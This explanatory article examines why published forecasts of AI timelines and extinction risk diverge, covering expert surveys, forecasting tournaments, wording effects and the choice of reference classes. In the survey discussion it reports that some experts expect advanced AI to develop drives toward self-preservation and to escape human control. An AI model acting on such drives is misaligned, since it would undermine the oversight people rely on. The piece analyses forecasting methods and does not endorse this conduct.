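# Reference class shopping and forking paths in AI risk estimates

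## What the published estimates say and how far apart they are

Reference class shopping is the practice of choosing a set of comparison cases, knowingly or not, because of the estimate it produces. Anyone who forecasts an event from the record of similar events has to decide which events count as similar, and that choice can determine the forecast. A related problem from statistics, called forking paths, occurs when a researcher runs and reports one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. Both problems arise in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), where analysts have few past cases and no agreed method.

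These forecasts are either timelines or risk estimates. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). Exact definitions of AGI vary, but it generally means a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people can. A risk estimate is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe of a stated size, sometimes by a stated year. People in the field call this probability "p(doom)". Published timelines differ by years or decades, and risk estimates differ by orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.1% and 10% are two orders of magnitude apart.

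### Basic concepts

A probability in these forecasts is a degree of belief, meaning how confident the forecaster is, because nobody can rerun the century many times and count how often AI kills everyone. Degrees of belief can still be tested across many forecasts, since about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen.

A prior is the probability a person assigns to a hypothesis before considering a given body of evidence. Bayes' rule updates it by multiplying the prior odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, if some evidence is ten times more likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe than in a safe one, someone who began at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) moves to about 9% (odds of 10 to 99). Someone who began at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) moves to about 53% (odds of 10 to 9). Their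 updated estimates differ by almost a factor of six, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

Priors often come from a base rate, which is how often an event happened within a reference class. A reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with car insurance. An insurer can compare a new customer with all drivers in the same city, or narrow the class by age or type of car, and each class has its own accident rate. The choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People disagree about whether AI catastrophe has any usable reference class. A forecast taken from a base rate is called an outside view, as opposed to an inside view, which is built from the details of the case.

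The idea of forking paths arose in significance testing, which uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if no real effect existed. By convention, many researchers claim an effect when the p-value is below 0.05. If there is no effect, that claim is a false positive. When no effect exists, one planned test at that threshold produces a false positive one time in twenty, and the rate is higher if the researcher can choose the test after seeing the data.

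### Headline forecasts

In September 2026 the risk figures reached a mass audience after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of Alignment Science, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. At the extremes, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, at effectively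 zero.

These numbers are hard to rank. Hubinger's covers ten years, while Hinton's, as reported, has no deadline. Amodei's covers bad outcomes that fall short of extinction. Axios also notes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, which differs from a considered estimate of one in ten.

Recent timelines vary just as widely. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the foremost AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. The review mainly uses AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

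The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives a much later date. It is a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, alongside a separate group of superforecasters with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. Its organisers define AGI strictly, as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster chose 2047.

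The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the panel's medians gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance would pass one half in the late 2050s. This arithmetic is rough, because the medians for different questions may not come from the same person, but it puts the panel even further from the laboratory leaders than the 2050 date suggests. Some of the difference may come from the panel's stricter definition of AGI.

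Estimates also depend on who is asked. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, based on responses from people who had volunteered forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose outlook is common in the AI safety community, so their median reflects the views of that community more than those of AI researchers at large.

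### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most headline figures come from individuals answering questions of their own choosing. The Forecasting Research Institute removed that source of variation in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they revised their forecasts and written reasons in discussion with a team. The organisers paid for accuracy and for reasons that persuaded others. Because they could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, they rewarded participants on those questions for predicting what the others would forecast.

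One question concerned the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, while a quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the published graph. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that the experts' upper quartile was therefore at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

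Commentary on the tournament has focused on the split between experts and superforecasters, whose medians differ by a factor of about eight. But among the AI experts alone, the upper quartile is 48 times the lower quartile, so knowing that someone is an AI expert doesn't narrow the range of likely answers much.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other over months of argument, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general, before they consider AI.

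The sample may not be representative. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long ranked AI among the main threats to humanity. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement noted dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox conclusions. All forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

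### Different events and deadlines

A good part of the spread in published estimates arises because forecasters answer different questions. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect roughly 10% or more of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Existential risks include extinction, but also permanent disempowerment or an unremovable totalitarian regime, in which everyone might stay alive. A forecaster can therefore consistently give a low chance of extinction and a much higher chance of existential catastrophe.

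This distinction mattered because the tournament set its extinction threshold at 5,000 survivors. Several teams argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in isolated tribes. That argument lowers the probability of extinction but barely changes the probability of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity. The experts' median was around eight times as high as the superforecasters' for extinction and around four times as high for the catastrophe.

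The 2026 expert panel gives a cleaner measurement because the same people answered for several deadlines and speeds of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The lowest and highest of these numbers differ by a factor of 125, more than the hundredfold gap quoted from the tournament, even though the panel and the event stayed the same. A newspaper that reported one of them as "the expert estimate" would be choosing a deadline and a scenario for its readers.

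Asking about a less severe event can even reverse which group gives the higher estimate. For an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk therefore do not reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

### Different definitions of human-level AI

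Timelines depend on definitions to a similar degree. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and 75% by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only 13% to AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI systems that fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. The figure for 2070 was only 3.8% when the event was a year in which world output exceeded 115% of its previous peak. A later deadline cannot make an event less likely, so the change of definition is the most obvious explanation for the drop from 21% by 2050 to 13% by 2070, though the later survey also had more respondents (78, against about 30) and they were not paid for accuracy.

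The best-known case comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at six leading venues. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace, Stewart and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year at which the average reached 50%.

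"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" asked survey respondents about human-level AI in two ways. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

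An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. It is hard to imagine a future in which 69 years separate the two. Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the gap, but they list several possible causes. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who received the version about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through examples may have led them to forecast later dates. Some may also have pictured physical work, or forecast adoption despite the instruction to consider feasibility.

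The survey also includes a purer test of wording, in which the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group reached 50% after 17 years and the second after 34. Sarma and colleagues put such framing effects at 10 to 15 years, but the difference here is 17. The 2047 date weights the two formats equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

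That 17-year effect is larger than the survey's best-known finding, the 13-year drop in the 50% date between the 2022 and 2023 waves. The drop is still evidence that opinion changed, because the same blend of formats produced both dates. But it is much better evidence for the direction of the change than for any particular year.

In the October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report another way to derive a date from the same survey. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it. Extending that pace in a straight line gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years implied by the 2047 date and far from the 93 years implied by the 2116 date for occupations. This agreement gives some reason to treat 2116 as the outlier. The journal version covers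 the 2022 and 2023 waves, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 wave as the most recent large expert survey. Its medians are thus three years old, and they had shifted by more than a decade in the one year between the two waves.

### Different wordings of the risk question

The same researchers varied their questions about catastrophe. All respondents in the table below answered a question about very bad outcomes, and each saw at most one of the three versions that mention disempowerment.

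| Event in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence, assumed to exist, has an extremely bad long-run impact, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

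Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more probable of the two, yet its median was twice as high. The 2022 wave, with about 150 respondents per version, produced the same medians of 5% and 10%. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. A likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Still, a factor of two is small compared with the gaps in the tournament, and all four medians are between 5% and 10%.

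The scale on which people answer can change their estimates far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' answers about existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question format. The median for human extinction by 2100 was 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in the other, where people had first seen example odds for rare events. Someone who thinks an outcome is "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds.

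It is unclear how far this applies to specialists. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a staff member expected a weaker effect in the tournament, because experts already held views and superforecasters are fluent in probabilities. A reader replied that an effect several orders of magnitude smaller would still change the estimates enormously. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. This gives some support to the staff member's view, since it makes a fall to one in a million less likely for those researchers.

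### Disagreement that remains

All the tournament's forecasters answered the same question with the same deadline, so wording cannot explain why some gave 12% and others 0.25%. Different timelines might, since a person who expects no AGI this century has little reason to expect extinction from it. The survey after the tournament allows a rough check. Among those who replied, the median superforecaster had given a 0.225% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median AI expert 2%. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, so the ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six. The check is weak, with 23 experts and slightly different definitions of extinction, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives.

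In the spring of 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work on their differences. The median estimate of the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100 was 32% among the worried participants and 1% among the sceptics. The organisers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how much opinion varies more widely. It does show that estimates can differ thirtyfold even when people answer the same precise question. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, many of the disagreements stemmed from differences in worldview that extend beyond AI.

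Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind such differences, asking them to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field defined AGI as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry professionals. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such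 risks.

The least worried respondents also knew least about safety concepts like instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field concludes that better communication should start with such concepts, but the data fit equally well with the possibility that people who already worry about AI go and read the safety literature. Only about 10% of those contacted replied, safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme. The clusters usefully describe the two camps, but a survey of this kind cannot show what put people in them.

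Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view about forecasts of AGI. Definitions account for some of the disagreement, but people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often come to very different conclusions. They still have to choose which past cases to compare with AI, which prior to start from, how to split the question into steps and which trend to extend. Once definition, deadline and wording are fixed, how much of the remaining gap do those choices produce?

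## The reference class problem

Forecasters who start from past frequencies must first choose a reference class. A single event belongs to many classes. The outcome is more common in some than in others, and nothing about the event singles out one class as correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, say the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome occurs at different rates in the two. The case then has two candidate probabilities, and the data don't determine which one to use.

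### Reichenbach's rule

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who held that probabilities are frequencies, gave the problem its name. In 1949, he wrote that an individual event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in Höltgen, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*). He recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. By this rule, a car insurer should prefer figures for drivers of the customer's age and type of car to figures for the whole city.

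The rule makes sense because extra detail usually makes the class more like the case being estimated, but each added detail also leaves fewer cases in the class. Roth and Tolbert describe an insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer counts only people identical to Alice, the class is empty. The insurer has to include people who differ from her in some respects, and can choose those respects in many ways, each with its own death rate.

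A variant of an old legal puzzle shows the rule failing. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only 10 of them paid. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that Alfred sneaked in is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule excludes the crowd, since the other two classes are narrower, but it cannot choose between scouts and Canadians, and the class of Canadian scouts contains nobody except Alfred. (Taken literally, these totals prove that Alfred paid: 9 scouts and 2 Canadians make 11 payers unless one person is both. With 11 payers in the crowd, the puzzle works as intended.)

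Reichenbach accepted the consequence. When reliable figures exist for two classes but not for their overlap, Reichenbach allowed no inference until someone collects more data. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that one can often do better. Thorn forms every pair consisting of one member of each class, and keeps the pairs in which both members have the outcome or neither does. If the outcome's frequency is *a* in one class and *b* in the other, the share of the remaining pairs that have it is

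*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Someone who belongs to both classes can be paired with themselves, so Thorn treats this share as that person's probability. For example, if 60% of residents of south-facing flats and 40% of third-floor residents own a car, a third-floor resident of a south-facing flat has a 50% chance of owning one.

The formula treats 50% as neutral, which is a problem for rare events. If two classes each give a 1% chance of a disaster, Thorn's formula returns about 0.01%, while a simple average returns 1%. An analyst who has settled on the classes can still change the answer a hundredfold by choosing how to combine them.

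### Whether the problem can be avoided

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, not just Reichenbach's view that probabilities are frequencies. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, it measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, so it depends on which evidence one includes. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features one uses to define the set-up.

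Estimates of p(doom) are degrees of belief, and they avoid the reference class problem only if a person's beliefs need nothing more than consistency with one another. The person can then pick any number without consulting a reference class, but nobody else has a reason to act on it. If the beliefs must also match observed frequencies, the person has to choose a reference class to decide which frequencies to match.

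Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemic one. The metaphysical problem is whether an event has one true probability. Hájek argues that probabilities are always relative to a description. There may be a definite chance that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50, but no definite chance without such a description. The epistemic problem is which description to rely on when acting, and it remains even if we accept this answer to the metaphysical one. A minister could accept that AI extinction has one probability as "a new technology" and another as "the arrival of a more capable species", and still not know which should guide policy.

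Höltgen grants that all probabilities depend on such choices but denies that this is a problem. Höltgen treats a probability as the output of a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the situation and a rule that turns it into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Other doctors could have used a different description and given a different number without making a mistake.

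Höltgen judges a method by whether it is calibrated on the cases one cares about, meaning that its probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. A long record can show whether it is. Höltgen calculates that if a method's predictions are off by 20 percentage points on average across a large population, only about a tenth of possible samples of 200 forecasts would show an error below 5 points. With samples of 500, the share falls to 0.4%.

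That defence only works for many forecasts. Höltgen concedes that someone who makes only a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, cannot assume the forecasts will be calibrated over so small a set, and suggests being more risk-averse then. A good record elsewhere still gives some reason to trust the forecast, but a weaker one.

Roth and Tolbert also distinguish large groups from single cases. Suppose two models of hospital readmission fit the data equally well overall, but for a large group of patients one predicts 20% and the other 60%. Those patients are themselves a reference class, and the hospital can count how many return. The count will show that at least one model is wrong and how to correct it. Two well-tested models therefore cannot keep disagreeing widely about many people, although they can still disagree about one person. Human extinction is also a single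 case, and nobody could count the outcome afterwards.

### The outside view

Psychologists came to reference classes by asking why people plan so badly. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) urged forecasters to consult the record of similar cases as well as the details of their own. In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman described where the idea came from. In the 1970s he was writing a school textbook with colleagues and asked each of them to write down how long the book would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one colleague, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven or eight years. The expert also rated Kahneman's group as slightly below average. The same person had thus given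 two incompatible forecasts, one based on the details of the project and the other on the record of similar groups.

The encyclopedia article *Reference class forecasting* divides the method into three steps: find a class of past projects, work out the distribution of their results, and place the new project in that distribution. Suppose a city budgets $1 billion for a tunnel and collects the records of 50 earlier tunnels. If half of them overran their budgets by more than 30%, and a fifth by more than 80%, the city needs a budget of $1.3 billion for an even chance of not exceeding it, and $1.8 billion for an 80% chance.

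The method suits building projects because there are many of them, their owners record the planned and final costs, and delays have recurring causes, such as optimistic planning and unexpected ground conditions. People can still argue about whether a road tunnel belongs with rail tunnels, but the plausible classes overlap heavily, and some governments have rules that fix the class for public projects in advance.

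Experiments on everyday tasks support the same conclusion. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, describes one in which people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish an essay 10 days before the deadline. They finished it one day before, as they said they had usually done with such tasks.

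There is some evidence that comparison classes help with less routine events. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues studied the reasons forecasters wrote for their predictions in geopolitical tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. They trained a text classifier to recognise when a forecaster had used a comparison class, and found that more accurate forecasters used comparison classes more often. For example, when forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch was in 2017.

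This is a correlation, and good forecasters may do many things well. Karvetski and colleagues also say that the outside view isn't guaranteed to be more accurate, since a shrewd judgment about an unusual leader will sometimes be better than a crude reference class. The questions closed within weeks or, at most, a little over a year, so the finding is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

### Reference class tennis

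Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects disaster, argues that the successes of the outside view don't carry over to AI. A student's next essay resembles the past ones about as closely as they resemble one another, so predicting it is like drawing another ball from a barrel already sampled many times. Old cases are little help in predicting a new one that differs from them more than they differ from one another.

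Yudkowsky was answering a blogger who had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. The blogger had put it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", with an alleged success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson used a different class, past jumps in growth rates. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated to a next phase in which the economy would double every one to two weeks.

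Yudkowsky proposed a third class, the origin of life and the start of design by humans rather than by evolution. Going by that class, anyone who predicts more of the same will be far too cautious. He calls such exchanges "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, the side that was right can say afterwards that the event obviously belonged to its class. LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* gives a smaller example, a dispute over whether to forecast the effects of the internet from those of agriculture or television. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can lead to the same kind of dispute.

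Yudkowsky also accused Hanson of using the outside view to cut off further argument, which Hanson denied in the comments. Hanson sees the inside and outside views as a continuum and asks how well grounded each side's concepts are, including whether concepts such as "self-improving" have a good record in past forecasts. Yudkowsky would remove the labels from the past events and ask how much one can infer about the new event from the facts alone. Both proposals require a forecaster to defend the choice of reference class, which is more useful than just naming one.

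Yudkowsky had made a related complaint on a mailing list in 2005. His *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* describes taking an outside view as looking up the last dozen attempts at much the same thing. Without such a list, the forecaster has to recall examples, and someone who believes a prediction will tend to remember the successful ones.

By 2021, people used the term "outside view" for much more than reference classes. In June of that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, proposed that they stop using it. Kokotajlo had heard the term applied to extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction. People had even filed one well-known model of AI timelines under both "outside view" and "inside view". Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference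 class, and worried that the other uses seemed credible because of experiments that had tested only reference classes. Kokotajlo suggested naming the actual method instead, since saying "I'm using a reference class" leads people to ask which class and why.

Yudkowsky replied below the post that a new label would not help, because people would call their method "reference class forecasting" instead. He said the method appeals to them because they can choose a class "whose samples yield the answer they want" and claim the authority of good forecasters. He suggested reserving the term for cases that pass the barrel test and calling everything else analogy.

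Another commenter thought the barrel test was only a matter of degree, because even predicting this year's Christmas shopping from the past ten years assumes that this year comes from the same distribution as those years, and other forecasting methods are just as open to wishful thinking. The objection is fair, but the degree matters. Someone predicting when they will finish shopping might reasonably use the last five years or the last ten and get nearly the same date. The classes that Hanson, Yudkowsky and the blogger chose led to different predictions about whether anything would happen at all.

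Manheim (2020), an experienced forecaster, accepts in *Multitudinous outside views* that reference classes are subjective and advises using many of them. The paper argues that every class depends on a prior model of how the world works. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might start from North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. A political scientist would prefer dictators, then dictators of small countries, then dictators of small nuclear powers who saw what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after Libya gave up its nuclear programme. That last class has one member, so Reichenbach's rule fails here as it did with Alfred.

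Kahneman gave similar advice in the 2023 interview, saying that if several classes agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they disagree, the forecaster needs to think more. Readers of Manheim's post complained that it didn't explain how to choose or weight the classes. One pointed out that the set of possible classes has no clear boundary, so a forecaster will consider only those that come to mind. Manheim answered that weights matter less than a causal model. Anyone who models a share price as a random walk, for example, knows to look up how much similar shares fluctuate instead of how high their prices are. A causal model helps with shares, where people have tested the models against decades of prices, but nobody has a comparably tested model of AI catastrophe.

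### Human extinction under five classes

A rough calculation of the chance of human extinction by 2100, about 75 years away, shows how much the choice of reference class matters. The five classes below have all appeared in arguments about AI and extinction. The inputs are round numbers chosen to illustrate the method.

The fossil record suggests that a mammal species typically lasts around a million years. Humans are mammals, so at a constant extinction rate their chance of dying out in 75 years is 75 in a million, or 0.0075%.

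People who worry about AI often point instead to species that met a more capable rival. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two other kinds of human, both disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory. Two cases cannot justify an extinction estimate of 100%. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival to the record, which gives 3 out of 4, or 75%.

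Sceptics prefer the class of technologies that people once feared would be catastrophic, such as nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and particle colliders. If the list has ten entries, none of which has ended humanity, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. Sceptics also use the class of predictions that the world would end. With 200 predictions, all of them wrong, the rule gives 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

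Estimating extinction risk from mass-casualty accidents requires extrapolation, since none has come close to killing everyone. The collapse of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed more than 100,000 people by the higher estimates. If one such accident happens per century, the expected number in 75 years is 0.75. Extinction would kill 80,000 times as many people. If an accident ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, the chance of extinction in those 75 years is 0.75 divided by 80,000, or about 0.0009%.

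| Reference class | Assumed record | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of human displaced by *Homo sapiens* | 2 of 2 disappeared | 75% |
| Technologies feared as catastrophic | 0 of 10 ended humanity | 8% |
| Predictions of the end of the world | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5% |
| Mammal species | One extinction per million years of a species' existence | 0.0075% |
| Mass-casualty accidents | One with 100,000 deaths per century | 0.0009% |

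The highest figure is about 80,000 times the lowest, a far wider gap than the 48-fold one between the quartiles of the AI experts' estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is close to the figure from failed prophecies, and the experts' upper quartile of 12% is not far from the figure for feared technologies, so someone who already believed either estimate could find a reference class to support it.

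Choices within a class also affect the estimate. The Neanderthals took thousands of years to disappear. If the 75% chance is spread evenly over 5,000 years, only about 1% falls within 75 years. A broader class of species that have had to live alongside more capable ones could include all mammals since 1500, of which about 80 out of 6,000 have died out, or about 0.2% per 75 years. Listing 100 feared technologies instead of ten lowers the estimate from 8% to 1%. For accidents, if a tenfold rise in deaths makes an accident only about three times as rare, the estimate rises from 0.0009% to about 0.3%.

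The zeros in two of the classes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a feared technology had ended humanity, nobody would be alive to list it, so any list people compile will show no human extinctions, however dangerous the technologies were. The mammal record avoids this bias because humans can observe other species dying out, but it mostly reflects natural hazards such as changes in climate, and none of those species built AI.

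An analyst who uses all five classes, as Manheim and Kahneman advise, still has to choose how to average them, and two standard averages differ by a factor of nearly 60. The ordinary average is 17%, almost all of it from the Neanderthals and Denisovans. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude and so gives the tiny figures more influence, is 0.3%.

### Whether AI extinction has a usable class

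The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that no reference class is good enough. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start from the premise that a state that imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If the state relies on a probability, someone must therefore be able to explain where the number came from.

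Their next premise is that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement. Induction works to the extent that the process behind the new event resembles the one behind the old events. The resemblance is very close for coin tosses, close enough for insurers in the case of car accidents, and weaker for geopolitical events.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI lies far beyond geopolitics on this scale. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that none of these bears on either of the main uncertainties: whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, and whether people would lose control of it. None of the five classes above contains a case of people losing control of a machine more capable than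 themselves, which supports their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor think deduction also fails to justify estimates of AI risk. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any whose impact has been observed, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and physics connects size to frequency. The calculation for accidents above uses the same method, but no physical law justifies it. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue needs an inductive or deductive basis of its own. Without one, a probability is a guess, and they conclude that governments should not base policy on it.

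The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournament and is one of Karvetski's co-authors, has defended using comparison classes for events that look unique. As of 2015 no country had left the euro, so a Greek exit seemed to have no precedent. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. He makes the same case for shocks such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

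The Soviet example also shows the limits of the approach. In the online discussion *Meta question here*, one participant argued that the collapse had quite a low probability based on the relevant reference classes. Another recalled that everyone they knew in the intelligence community between 1987 and 1989 expected the Soviet Union to last ten years at most, partly because contacts from would-be defectors and informants were rising so fast. If that recollection is accurate, details of the case were more useful than the reference class.

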